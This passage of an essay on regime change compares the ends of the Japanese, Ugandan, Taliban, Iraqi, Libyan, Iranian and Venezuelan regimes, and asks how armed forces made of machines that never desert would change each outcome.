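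Both views are compatible with the sources. Japanese officials burned many documents, and much of the testimony dates from after the war. In his notes to the same article, Hasegawa objects that Frank distrusts late testimony but relies on a statement Suzuki made in December 1945. He also points out that only one diary records Hirohito naming the atomic bomb at the night meeting of 9–10 August, and that several men who were there did not mention it. The telegram to Moscow is strong evidence that Hiroshima alone had not changed policy within a day. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the bombs by 9 August, because the news from Nagasaki and from Manchuria reached the same men within hours.

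Hasegawa and Frank agree that Hirohito's decision was the immediate cause of the surrender, and that people close to him feared a popular revolt. Navy Minister Yonai Mitsumasa privately called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they let the government end the war without admitting how bad things were at home.

A ruler whose machines could put down any uprising would have less to fear from a starving population, and so less reason to surrender, though a blockade could still deprive the machines of fuel and metals. He might also have nobody like Konoe to argue for peace. But he could still lose confidence in his military plans or fear for his own life, and either might be enough to make him surrender.

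### Getting the armies to obey

Frank divides Japan's surrender into two steps. A legitimate authority had to decide to surrender, and then the armed forces had to comply. The Joint Chiefs had warned in the spring of 1945 that the armed forces might not comply with such a decision. If they had fought on, the Allies would have had to defeat four or five million men one force at a time, in Japan, on the Asian mainland and across the Pacific.

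Some officers in Tokyo did resist. On the night of 14 August, Major Hatanaka Kenji and other officers from the army ministry tried to isolate the emperor from advisers they believed had misled him. According to HistoryNet, they needed the support of the Imperial Guards Division at the palace and the Eastern District Army, whose troops held the capital. According to Time, they told a guards commander that the high command had approved the plan. When the division's general, Mori Takeshi, refused to join them, they shot him and forged an order in his name. The coup failed because Anami and the other senior officers did not support it. General Tanaka Shizuichi, commander of the Eastern District Army, went to the palace before dawn and sent the guardsmen back to barracks, and Anami killed himself.

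The armies abroad worried Tokyo more. In August 1945 Time's *Job for an Emperor* counted at least 2.5 million undefeated troops in Japan and almost as many overseas. The commanders in China and Southeast Asia at first announced that they would not comply with the surrender, and it took several days to secure their obedience. Frank thinks the Soviet attack mattered most here, because these commanders knew little about atomic bombs but understood the threat from the Red Army. He thinks this is why Hirohito cited the Soviet attack, and not the bombs, in his 17 August message to the troops. In his notes, Hasegawa is more cautious about the wording, since aides drafted the message and may have completed it by 15 August.

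At Atsugi airfield near Tokyo, Captain Kozono Yasuna told the thousand men of his naval air group that the emperor's advisers had deceived him. He let them choose whether to stay, and all of them stayed. *A Divine Nation Does Not Surrender!* (2026), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes how the mutiny ended mostly through persuasion. The navy feared that force would spread the revolt and wreck the surrender, so it sent officers to reason with the mutineers. On 20 August Prince Takamatsu told two of Kozono's officers that the emperor truly wished to surrender. They believed him and took the message back. Kozono, delirious with malaria, went to hospital under sedation. About 80 airmen flew off in 34 aircraft to continue the war, but the revolt was over within days.

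If the armed forces had been machines built to obey the ruler, Frank's second step, their compliance with the surrender, would have taken a single transmission. Hatanaka could not have deceived them with a forged order if they checked orders cryptographically. But they would have obeyed a plotter who stole the ruler's codes, whereas General Mori refused to join Hatanaka and General Tanaka sent the guards home.

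Kozono's objection would be harder to answer if it were built into machines. He accepted that the order existed but doubted that the emperor meant it freely, and Takamatsu could settle that doubt in person. A ruler who expected capture might instruct his machines to ignore any surrender made under duress. Then even a genuine order might not stop them, and nobody could change that by persuasion.

### Rule through Japanese ministries

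In June 1945 the Allies found no government in Germany that they were willing to work through, but in Japan they later found an emperor whose orders the armed forces had just obeyed and ministries that still functioned. Truman approved the American occupation policy on 6 September. It directed General Douglas MacArthur, the supreme commander, to govern through the existing Japanese authorities, including the emperor, as long as this served American aims. Its drafters wanted to use as few troops and resources as possible and judged that Japanese society would respond better to its own institutions. MacArthur had prepared proclamations imposing direct military rule but dropped them in early September after the foreign minister, Shigemitsu Mamoru, appealed to him.

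American officials had expected the emperor to be useful. Their draft proclamation for him, which the U.S. State Department has published, ordered his forces and his people to comply with whatever the occupation commander required. MacArthur could then send instructions to the ministries, keep the power to overrule them, and leave Japanese officials to carry out the work. This depended on those officials choosing to serve him, and nearly all did. An automated administration would work for the occupiers without any such choice if they obtained the ruler's credentials, but it might not work at all if he destroyed the credentials first.

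## Uganda in 1979, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003

Large parts of the armies of Idi Amin, the Taliban and Saddam Hussein ran, went home or changed sides while their rulers were still ordering them to fight. Germany's army, by contrast, fought on until the Allies had overrun the country, and Japan's forces stopped when the emperor told them to. Amin's government fell less than six months after he started a war with Tanzania, the Taliban's fell after two months of American bombing, and Saddam's fell less than three weeks after the invasion of Iraq began.

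Analysts disagree about why the Afghan and Iraqi regimes collapsed so quickly. Some point to American technology, others to the defenders' lack of skill, and others to defection. These explanations lead to different predictions about an internally automated regime, whose soldiers could not desert.

### Tanzania's march on Kampala

Amin took power in Uganda in a military coup in 1971 and ruled by terror. His soldiers began raiding Tanzania in October 1978, and on 25 October between 2,000 and 3,000 of them invaded the Kagera area in north-western Tanzania. They met little resistance, and in November Amin announced that he had annexed all Tanzanian land north of the Kagera River. President Julius Nyerere brought up 8,000 to 10,000 troops, and by January they had recovered the lost territory. Over the whole war Tanzania mobilised about 150,000 men against a Ugandan army of about 20,000.

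Nyerere then sent his army into Uganda. About 2,000 Ugandan exiles fought alongside it, many of them followers of Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown. On 23 and 24 February 1979 three Tanzanian brigades and a battalion of exiles attacked Masaka, a town south-west of the capital, Kampala. Tanzanian artillery shelled the town first, and most of the garrison fled.

Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, tried to save Amin by sending about 4,500 troops, many of them through the airport at Entebbe. The Palestine Liberation Organization supplied several hundred fighters. On 10 March a force of about 2,000 Ugandans and 1,000 Libyans with 18 tanks attacked at Lukaya, on the road from Masaka to Kampala. The Tanzanians and exiles had about 7,000 men but only three tanks, and on the first day one of their brigades, made up largely of inexperienced men, fell back in disorder. Another brigade counter-attacked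 the next day and won the battle. About 200 Ugandans and 200 Libyans died, along with eight Tanzanians and one exile.

After Lukaya, Amin's army disintegrated, and the Tanzanians met only scattered resistance on the way to Kampala. On 7 April they took Entebbe, killed more than 300 Libyans and ended the airlift. They captured Kampala on 10 and 11 April. Amin escaped abroad, and Tanzanian troops occupied the rest of the country by 3 June.

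Only about 1,000 soldiers defended Kampala. Around 1,000 Ugandan soldiers died in the whole war and the Tanzanians captured about 3,000, so even if all those losses came before the battle for the city, some 16,000 of Amin's original 20,000 men were still alive and free. Some were stationed elsewhere, but most had probably fled or gone home. Few Ugandan units joined the invaders, so most soldiers who defected did so by fleeing.

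The Libyans took over more of the fighting from the Ugandans. As foreigners, they could not take off their uniforms and disappear into a village, which made them somewhat like machines. But there were too few of them to hold the country alone.

Tanzania lost 373 soldiers and the exiles about 150. The Soviet and Polish armies that took Berlin in 1945 had about 150 times their combined total dead or missing in a little over two weeks. Berlin had far more defenders, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of how many fewer soldiers an invader loses when most of the defenders go home.

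### Sixty days in Afghanistan

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, had ruled most of Afghanistan since 1996 and sheltered al-Qaeda, the group that attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. The Northern Alliance, a coalition of militias, still held 10–15% of the country. The Taliban had about 40,000 to 50,000 troops, including 8,000 to 12,000 foreigners, many of them from al-Qaeda.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist then at the US Army War College, reconstructed the campaign in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (2002) from 46 interviews, mostly with American soldiers and airmen. He reports that American aircraft began bombing on 7 October but at first found few large fixed targets. By 15 October small teams of American special forces had arrived to join the Northern Alliance's commanders. The teams looked for Taliban positions and directed aircraft to drop precision-guided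 bombs on them. South of the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif, one team travelled on mountain ponies with the cavalry of General Abdul Rashid Dostum.

Dostum's men took several villages in late October. The Taliban then made a stand at Bai Beche, a hamlet with old Soviet-built trenches, and sent all their available reserves there. American aircraft bombed the position for more than two days, but enough defenders survived to stop Dostum's first attack. On 5 November his cavalry overran the defenders. The Taliban had nothing left to stop him, and Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 10 November. Kabul, the capital, fell without a fight three days later.

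Most of the defections came in these weeks. About 3,000 Taliban troops surrendered in and around Mazar-i-Sharif, and many others changed sides during the fighting at a pass just south of the city. Up to 5,000 more surrendered at Konduz on 26 November after a 12-day siege. The troops who surrendered in these two places alone made up roughly a sixth to a fifth of the Taliban's original strength.

In the south, two anti-Taliban leaders, Hamid Karzai and Gul Agha Shirzai, advanced from opposite directions on Kandahar, the Taliban's stronghold. On 18 November Karzai's men were ready to abandon the town of Tarin Kowt when American aircraft destroyed a Taliban column approaching on an open road. Al-Qaeda fighters resisted much harder in early December, north and south of Kandahar. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, fled the city on the night of 6 December, 60 days after the bombing began. The Taliban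 returned to power in 2021.

### Saddam's fear of his own officers

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 with large armies of their own. Researchers later learned an unusual amount about the defenders. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study led by Kevin Woods, draws on interviews with dozens of senior Iraqis and on thousands of captured documents and recordings. The former officers interviewed had reason to blame a fallen dictator for their defeat, but the recordings date from Saddam's years in power. In one from 1999, he told party members that a coup against him would not work.

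Iraq's officers had repeatedly overthrown its governments, and Saddam thought his own army more dangerous than any foreign one. During his war with Iran in the 1980s, he built up the Republican Guard, a better-equipped force meant to be loyal to him personally, but some of its members joined a failed coup attempt in the 1990s. He then added the Special Republican Guard and several militias, including the Fedayeen Saddam and the al-Quds force, so that no single organisation could seize power. One senior Guard officer recalled that after the uprisings of 1991, Saddam's first priority was protecting the regime, followed by regional threats such as Iran, and lastly an American-led attack.

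Saddam's precautions kept his armed forces from working together:

- The regular army had to stay in an outer ring, with the Republican Guard closer to the centre of the country. Only the Special Republican Guard could enter Baghdad.
- The army could not have maps of the capital it might have to defend.
- Commanders could not coordinate their plans with the units beside them. The Special Republican Guard's commander recalled that "no other units were ever allowed near our unit".
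- Moving even a small unit in peacetime often needed Saddam's personal approval.
- Senior officers avoided meeting socially, in case the security services suspected a plot.

Specialists call such measures coup-proofing. They kept Saddam in power but badly weakened Iraq's defences. He forbade rigorous training because an exercise might turn into a coup, and he chose commanders for their loyalty or family ties. After American air strikes in 1998, he divided the country into four regions under trusted party men because he feared new uprisings. The military adviser in one region was a former naval officer who had never coordinated large land forces.

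Saddam also doubted that the Americans would come. They had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 soldiers, and Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. He expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion through the United Nations. In December 2002, three months before the war, he imposed a new plan for the defence of Baghdad, apparently without consulting his more competent generals. Few of them objected, since he usually punished people for bringing him bad news.

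### The drive on Baghdad

The Iraq War began on 20 March 2003 with an American strike on a Baghdad residence called Dora Farm, which Saddam had reportedly not visited since 1995. Iraqi commanders expected weeks of bombing before any ground attack, as in 1991, but the ground forces crossed the border as the air campaign was starting. The American 3rd Infantry Division advanced up the west side of the Euphrates, and the 1st Marine Division attacked Baghdad from the east. Well over 100,000 American and British troops took part.

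The 3rd Infantry Division mostly screened off the cities along its route and drove past them. Fedayeen fighters attacked it, and thousands of them died. When the Americans did not enter the cities, party officials there took this as a victory and reported one to Baghdad.

Lieutenant General Raad Hamdani, who commanded the Republican Guard's II Corps south of Baghdad, correctly expected the main attack to come through the Karbala Gap, a narrow passage between the city of Karbala and a lake. Saddam had forbidden the Guard to deploy west of the Euphrates, where the gap lies, but Hamdani had already sent two battalions across. His superiors refused to let him send a third. Saddam had decided that the real threat would come from Jordan, and a Russian intelligence report of 24 March supported this view. He tried to turn his forces westwards, which gave American aircraft more targets on the roads.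 The units left in the gap could hold the 3rd Infantry Division for no more than a couple of hours.

Units behind the front were losing their men. By 25 March, men of the al-Quds force near al-Hillah, south of Baghdad, were leaving their posts. Only about 200 fighters remained in the southern city of Samawah by the end of March. The local leaders left on 3 April without telling even their guards where they were going, and looters were on the streets the next morning.

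The al-Nida Division of the Republican Guard was the best-equipped division in Iraq, and it never fought American ground troops. Its commander said he had 13,000 soldiers when the war began, fewer than 2,000 when he was ordered to withdraw to Baghdad, and fewer than 1,000 by the time he was in position there. About 50 of the division's more than 500 armoured vehicles crossed the last bridge. American aircraft had dropped leaflets warning the division of what was coming. According to the commander, soldiers who then lived through an air attack believed the leaflets, and more of them deserted every day.

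On 9 April a crowd in central Baghdad watched American marines help to pull down a statue of Saddam, who had gone into hiding.

### Technology, skill or defection

Admirers of the campaign against the Taliban thought it showed a new way of making war, which they called the Afghan model. Special forces find the targets, precision weapons destroy them, and a local ally occupies the ground. Andres, Wills and Griffith (2005) pointed out in *Winning With Allies* that about 50 special forces soldiers had done what planners thought would take 50,000 American ground troops. They thought the model would work elsewhere and help bring stability and democracy by strengthening local allies. The Taliban's return makes the claim about stability and democracy look doubtful, but it doesn't bear on how the regime fell.

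Biddle agrees that American bombing was essential but denies that it won the war by itself. Early in the campaign the Taliban stood on ridge tops, where special forces could sometimes spot them from eight to ten kilometres away, and bombs easily destroyed these positions. The defenders learned fast, and by 22 October they were smearing their vehicles with mud. Al-Qaeda's fighters later hid so well that American and Afghan troops found them only by coming under fire. In March 2002 American forces trained every surveillance system they had on a battlefield ten kilometres square, but found fewer than half of al-Qaeda's positions before soldiers reached them on the ground.

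Bombs also failed to kill everyone they hit. In November 2001 prisoners who had revolted in a fortress near Mazar-i-Sharif held out in a few underground rooms through seven 2,000-pound bombs, and surrendered only when their captors flooded the rooms with cold water. Biddle compares this with the Italian village of Cassino in 1944, where German troops endured 300 tons of bombs in a day and then repelled the infantry attack.

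Biddle concludes that precision weapons bring victory when the ground troops exploiting them are at least as capable as the defenders. The Northern Alliance was about as capable as the Afghan Taliban, so it defeated them easily. Against al-Qaeda, local allies often struggled even with American air support. Biddle wrote in 2002 that the Afghan model, which combined local allies with American air power and special forces, would be risky in Iraq unless the United States also sent large ground forces, because the Iraqi opposition had no trained army. The United States did send large ground forces in 2003, although in northern Iraq special forces again fought beside a local ally, the Kurds. In *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, which covers both wars, Biddle again judged the model to be of limited use.

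Another explanation is that Afghan commanders are unusually willing to change sides. Many had known each other since the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and switching carried less shame than it would in most armies. Biddle replies that the defections were "effects, not causes". Special forces commanders in the north saw few defections before the battle of Bai Beche, and the mass surrenders came only after it had decided the campaign there.

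His account of the order of events is convincing for the north. It rests mostly on American witnesses, who might not have known about a private bargain between Afghan commanders, but a large number of secret deals would probably have shown in the fighting, and the Taliban fought hard at Bai Beche. The defections could also have been both an effect of the defeat and a cause of the regime's quick end. As in a coup, commanders chose according to who they expected to win, and after Bai Beche they expected the Taliban to lose. Thousands of men gave up when they heard about the defeat in that one valley, and so the Taliban lost the country within five weeks.

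Machines would not have given up, and if all of the Taliban's troops had resisted like al-Qaeda's, the Northern Alliance would have had to fight for Kabul and storm Konduz. By Biddle's argument, it might not have been good enough to win those battles. The United States would then have needed many of the 50,000 soldiers its planners had expected to send. It could still have won, but more slowly and with far more deaths.

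In Iraq the three explanations are harder to separate. *Why Was the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion So Weak?* (Hosmer, 2007), a RAND study based on interviews with former senior Iraqi officials, attributes the rapid collapse to several factors, including Saddam's strategic misjudgements. The other factors were closely connected in the al-Nida Division, where accurate bombing frightened soldiers into going home. Technology worked there largely by causing desertion, which it could not do to a division of robots. An automated division would still have lost the vehicles that were destroyed, but not those that were abandoned. The al-Nida commander said that most of the lost vehicles had been destroyed or abandoned but did not say how many of each, so it is unclear how much difference automation would have made.

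The Iraqi army's lack of skill also came partly from Saddam's fear of his officers, since he would not let them train or plan together. A ruler who trusted his machines could have put them in Baghdad and let them coordinate. Hamdani had proposed using Iraq's towns and cities to offset American technology. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis doubts that this would have saved the regime, because the two sides were so unequal, but thinks considerably more of the invaders would have died. Automation would not have corrected Saddam's mistaken belief that the attack was coming from Jordan.

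### Five defeats compared

The table sets these wars beside those of 1945. Durations run to the fall or surrender of the government.

| Case | Duration | Invading force | Local allies | How much depended on defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1945 | 11 months from the Normandy landings | Several million Allied troops, including 2.5 million in the attack towards Berlin | None of importance | Little. Many men deserted, but the army fought until the Allies had destroyed it |
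| Japan 1945 | 3 years 8 months from Pearl Harbor | None on the four main islands before the surrender; Soviet armies in Manchuria | None of importance | Little. The armed forces stopped because they obeyed the emperor |
| Uganda 1979 | Under 6 months from the seizure of Kagera | Tanzania, with about 150,000 men mobilised in all; three brigades took Kampala | About 2,000 exiles | Much. Most of the army fled or went home |
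| Afghanistan 2001 | 60 days | About 50 American special forces by the count of Andres and colleagues, with air power | Northern Alliance and southern militias, who did most of the ground fighting | Much, but mainly after the defeat at Bai Beche |
| Iraq 2003 | Under 3 weeks | Well over 100,000 American and British troops | Kurdish forces in the north; none on the main route to Baghdad | Much of the speed; probably not the outcome |

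The quick victories all came against armies that largely stopped fighting. The invaders in Uganda and Afghanistan also had local allies who could provide a government once the old one had gone. So did Vietnam when it overthrew Cambodia's Khmer Rouge in 1979, a fourth case in the post-war count of regimes ended by foreign force. Its army brought Cambodian officers who had fled the regime. Conquest has therefore depended more on what people inside a country do than a list of invasions suggests.

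It is hard to say how many of these regimes would have survived with armies that never deserted. Uganda's seems the most likely. The Tanzanian army was large but partly untrained, and one of its brigades broke at Lukaya against a force of about 3,000. Nyerere might have stopped at the border, or at Masaka, if he had faced 20,000 defenders who would not desert. The Taliban would have faced the United States, which had just lost nearly 3,000 people in an attack on its own soil and could have sent the army it held back. Saddam would almost certainly have lost.

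If all three regimes had survived, the count of regimes ended by foreign powers since 1946 would fall from ten to seven, and the median lifetime of a regime that only invasion could end would rise from about 320 years to about 450. With so few events, that change is well within the uncertainty of the rate, so defection matters more for the cost of each war than for the number of regimes that fell.

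Governments are still less likely to invade when they expect a hard war. The United States could attack the Taliban with a few dozen men on the ground partly because the Taliban's soldiers were likely to abandon the regime, and a government that expected to fight for every town might not have gone to war. Three campaigns are too few to show how large that effect would be, but these easy victories are poor evidence of how hard it would be to defeat a regime whose forces kept fighting.

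## Air strikes and the seizure or killing of leaders without occupation

Ground troops took the capital in Uganda, Afghanistan and Iraq, but in 2026 the United States attacked two autocracies without occupying them. In January its forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that lasted about two and a half hours. In February it joined Israel in bombing Iran, and the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In December Maduro's former vice-president was governing Venezuela and Khamenei's son was Iran's supreme leader.

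An attacker who does not occupy a country cannot take over its government. Someone inside has to act, such as a ruler who gives in, rivals who overthrow him or a successor who changes course.

### Coercion by bombing

Bombing can destroy an army so that other troops can advance, as it did at Bai Beche. It can also coerce, which means hurting a government until it chooses to give in. The political scientist Robert Pape gave the best-known account of coercion from the air in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He wrote the target's decision as a formula:

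R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of resisting. B is what the target hopes to keep by resisting, and p(B) is the chance that it will keep it. C is what the target would lose by resisting, and p(C) is the chance of that loss. The target concedes when R falls below zero.

Bombing cities, which Pape calls punishment, raises C. Denial lowers p(B) by wrecking the target's military plan, so that fighting on looks pointless. Decapitation means attacking leaders and their communications in the hope of paralysing the state or provoking a coup. Pape studied 33 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991 and concluded that denial could work but punishment almost never did, because bombed populations rarely turned on their governments. He also attributes Japan's surrender to denial, arguing that the blockade and the Soviet attack made the plan to defend the home islands hopeless and that the atomic bombs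 mattered much less.

A demand that a ruler give up power is especially hard to enforce with air strikes. Suppose staying in office is worth 100 to him and he sees an even chance of outlasting the bombing. He will then resist unless he expects resistance to cost him more than 50. He may care little about dead civilians and ruined bridges, and a great deal about the possibility of being imprisoned or killed if he resigns.

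Colonel John Warden, an American air force planner who worked on the 1991 campaign against Iraq, thought that precise attacks on a state's leaders could paralyse the state. Saddam survived that campaign and no coup followed. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested Pape's argument statistically in 2001, using campaigns up to 1999. They found that governments gave in more often when their armed forces were vulnerable, but the vulnerability of civilians made no difference.

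Kosovo fits the theory less well. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 without doing much damage to the Serbian army in the province, yet Slobodan Milošević withdrew his troops. Analysts still disagree about whether he did so because he feared a ground invasion, the loss of Russian support or further damage to Serbia's economy. He gave up the province but stayed in office for another 16 months, until crowds protested against a stolen election and the police did little to stop them.

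### Libya in 2011

Air power helped to end Muammar Gaddafi's regime. A revolt began in February 2011, and army units in eastern Libya changed sides before any foreign aircraft arrived. Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, sent armoured columns against the rebels. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation. Two days later French aircraft attacked the columns, which had reached the edge of Benghazi, the rebels' main city. As Jackson (2026) notes in *An Unlearned Lesson*, the humanitarian intervention then became an operation to remove Gaddafi.

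NATO flew about 9,700 strike sorties in seven months. The ground war was close to a stalemate for much of that time. Rebels advanced along the coast after aircraft destroyed the tanks in front of them, and fell back when government troops switched to pickup trucks that pilots could not tell from the rebels' own. NATO also bombed command posts and Gaddafi's compounds. His government reported that a strike on 30 April had killed one of his sons, but Gaddafi survived and his forces kept fighting.

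The decisive advance came from the mountains south-west of Tripoli. France dropped weapons to the rebels there, and Qatar sent arms and trainers and later admitted that hundreds of its soldiers had served in Libya. In August these rebels reached Tripoli as some of its residents rose up, and most of the city's defenders soon gave up. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi near Sirte on 20 October, after aircraft hit his convoy.

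Libya supports Biddle's argument that precision weapons bring victory when the troops exploiting them are good enough, and it took five months to make the rebels good enough. The rebels also owed much to the units that defected in February, bringing weapons and officers with them. Without those units, the revolt might have ended before the Security Council voted. A revolt against an automated army would have to begin without defectors.

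### The attack on Iran

Iran's rulers faced nationwide protests in January 2026, and rights groups said the crackdown had killed thousands. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. President Trump told Iranians to "take over your government", and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, promised to create the conditions for them to do so. Jackson says that the two governments' main aim was to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon, which it did not have, and that regime change was also a core aim, particularly for Netanyahu. In June, however, Vice President JD Vance said that the war was about the nuclear programme and that an uprising was the Iranian people's business.

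No uprising followed. Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026), an agency report, describes exiled groups that competed to succeed the regime and ended up more divided. The authorities cut off the internet and began a new wave of arrests and repression, while their supporters held the streets. Mahmood Amiry Moghaddam, who directs the group Iran Human Rights, said the authorities had used the war as a pretext.

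The regime also replaced its dead commanders and had a procedure for replacing its leader. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March. According to official accounts quoted by Azarmehr (2026) in *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, 59 members attended and 49 voted for him.

By early December the new leader had not appeared in public, and Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* reports that no new photograph or recording of him had come out since the war began. His condition is disputed:

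- Israeli officials quoted by Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, say that he survived the strike that killed his father but is badly wounded.
- President Masoud Pezeshkian called him completely healthy in September and said he had met him twice, once for more than seven hours. In August Pezeshkian had called communication with him "very difficult".
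- Azarmehr, an opponent of the regime, doubts that he is alive, but his evidence is mostly inconsistencies in official videos and stories.

The government has kept working in his absence. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making decisions. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* relays Reuters reports that commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, dominated wartime decisions. Reinhard Schulze, a scholar of Islam whose analysis appears in Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?*, names six men who he thinks hold the real power and use the supreme leader's religious authority to justify their decisions. This is his assessment of informal power, as no official body of six exists.

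### The Strait of Hormuz and the blockade

Iran responded to the bombing by attacking countries in the region that host American bases and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil used to pass. Brent crude, the main oil benchmark, cost $72.48 a barrel just before the war and briefly reached $126.41 on 30 April.

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire that began on 8 April. Direct talks in Islamabad then failed to produce a lasting settlement, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. According to the Russian magazine Эксперт's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*, the blockade began on 13 April, was suspended under a preliminary peace agreement on 18 June and resumed on 13 July. Two days before it resumed, Trump declared that the ceasefire was over, as Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran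 agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*. The two sides talked again at the United Nations in September, and traded limited strikes in October and November that the American government tried to keep quiet.

On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. Trump no longer thought a deal necessary and said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. According to CBS News' *Live Updates*, the White House insists that the strait is open and safe. Shipping analysts at Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in or near it between 1 and 27 November. Oil still cost over 30% more than before the war. Iran has thus made the passage dangerous without stopping all traffic.

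### Claims of damage and evidence of rebuilding

American officials claimed to have destroyed most of Iran's military power. Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?*, an opinion piece, compares several of these claims with later findings by the BBC, the Daily Telegraph and others. The shipping figure in the table comes from CBS News.

| American claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| June 2025, after an earlier round of strikes: Trump said the main uranium enrichment sites were "completely and totally obliterated" | Analysts saw work on tunnel entrances near Fordow, one of the sites. In November 2026 the State Department offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear facilities |
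| 1 April 2026: Trump said Iran's navy was gone | Britain's naval monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships across the region in November |
| 8 April 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran could no longer build missiles | The BBC found construction at two or more major missile sites and twelve other bases. Iranian media showed a new underground missile base |

Both the damage and the rebuilding may be real. The Pentagon estimated the attacks had destroyed up to 90% of the industry behind Iran's drones, missiles and navy. Outsiders cannot easily check this figure, and they cannot tell from construction work how many missiles Iran can make. The film of the underground base came from the regime's media, which had reason to impress, and it is weak evidence of when the base was built. The reward offer is better evidence against the 2025 claim, because it suggests the American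 government does not know what Iran still has.

### A stronger regime or a surviving one

The argument that the war strengthened the regime rests mainly on the harm it did to the attackers. Iran's leaders learned that they could lose a supreme leader and many commanders and still hold the country, and that closing the strait hurt American voters. Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in November, and Vance blamed the war. A future American president may therefore be more reluctant to attack. Foreign attacks can also rally people to a government they dislike, though nobody has measured how far that happened here.

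Iran's economy, however, is in deep trouble. The International Monetary Fund expects it to shrink by 7.6% in 2026. Prices in the month to 21 November were 85.8% higher than a year earlier, and the currency fell to a record low of three million rials to the dollar. According to American military assessments, Iran's power to act across the region is substantially degraded. An analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London said that surviving did not mean Iran had emerged stronger. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute says in *‘Break the blockade’*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel, that Iranian officials are divided over whether to attack the blockade, because some believe that the country is not close to collapse and that a new war could make them lose control of security at home.

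The evidence suggests that Iran as a whole survived rather than grew stronger, though the Revolutionary Guards probably gained power within a poorer state. By the definition Geddes and colleagues use, the regime has not ended, because an existing body chose the new leader under existing rules. If the Guards now choose the rulers and the clerics only approve them, researchers might later date a new autocratic regime from 2026.

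Jackson compares the Iranian war with five earlier attempts at regime change in the Middle East, including Suez in 1956 and Libya. He thinks the American and Israeli leaders repeated two old mistakes by assuming that military superiority would let them shape another country's politics and by expecting the killing of leaders to work as a "magic bullet". Five cases from one region cannot establish a general rule, and Jackson notes that the 1953 coup in Iran arguably succeeded for a quarter of a century. But the Iranian war fits his description. The attackers killed the leader on the first day, and only the people who already ran the country were able to take his place.

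### The seizure of Nicolás Maduro

American forces bombed targets across northern Venezuela in the early hours of 3 January 2026 to suppress its air defences, while a special operations force took Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, from their compound in Caracas. They flew the couple to New York to face drug-trafficking charges, to which both pleaded not guilty. About 80 people died, including 32 Cuban military and security personnel but no Americans. UN officials and experts in international law said the raid violated the UN Charter.

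Venezuela's top court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and she was acting president by 5 January. She called the raid a kidnapping but then did much of what the United States wanted. Her government released hundreds of political prisoners, which Trump said had helped avert a second wave of attacks. It also passed a law giving private companies control over oil production and sales. The Trump administration has since collected more than $13 billion from sales of Venezuelan oil and uses the payments as leverage over her.

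The promised political change has been slow. Global Voices' *Camino a la transición en Venezuela* (2026) describes the American plan as stabilisation, then economic recovery and reconciliation, and finally a political transition. Rodríguez told an interviewer that holding elections before rebuilding the country would be irresponsible, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). She argued in October that only someone with deep knowledge of the Venezuelan state could lead the process, MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports.

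Talks with part of the opposition began in August. ČT24's *Venezuela zruší zákon, který zakázal opozičním politikům zastávat veřejné funkce*, a Czech report based on AFP, says that Washington chose the opposition participants. They did not include María Corina Machado, the opposition's best-known leader, who returned from exile on 25 October. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026), an article by the paper's automated newsroom that cites a State Department briefing, says that Washington wants Venezuela to renew its top court by the end of the year and its electoral authority soon after. Under this plan, Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. Venezuela still had no election date in early December.

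El Espectador's *La captura de Maduro abrió una nueva etapa* concludes that much of the apparatus built under Maduro and his predecessor Hugo Chávez is still in place. Rodríguez's brother Jorge heads the legislature, and the electoral council that declared Maduro the winner of the disputed 2024 election remains. However, Machado can now campaign freely, whereas a year earlier she was in exile after more than a year in hiding.

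So far the United States has changed Venezuela's leader and foreign policy but not its regime. Iran's forced change of shah in 1941 is a close precedent. Djuve and colleagues count that change as the end of a regime, and they might count Venezuela too, given how much control Washington has over its government. If a fair election follows in 2027, coders may decide that the election ended the old regime.

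Trump wrote in December, "We won the war in Venezuela in one day". Rodríguez gave in because she feared another attack, needed the oil money, and could expect to stay in office if she did. Iran's leaders had less to gain from giving in, since their enemies had publicly called for their overthrow.

### What usually follows a leader's death

Most autocratic regimes outlive their leaders. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime remained in power after 92% of the deaths. Insiders usually have more to lose from fighting over the succession than from accepting one of their own as the new leader.

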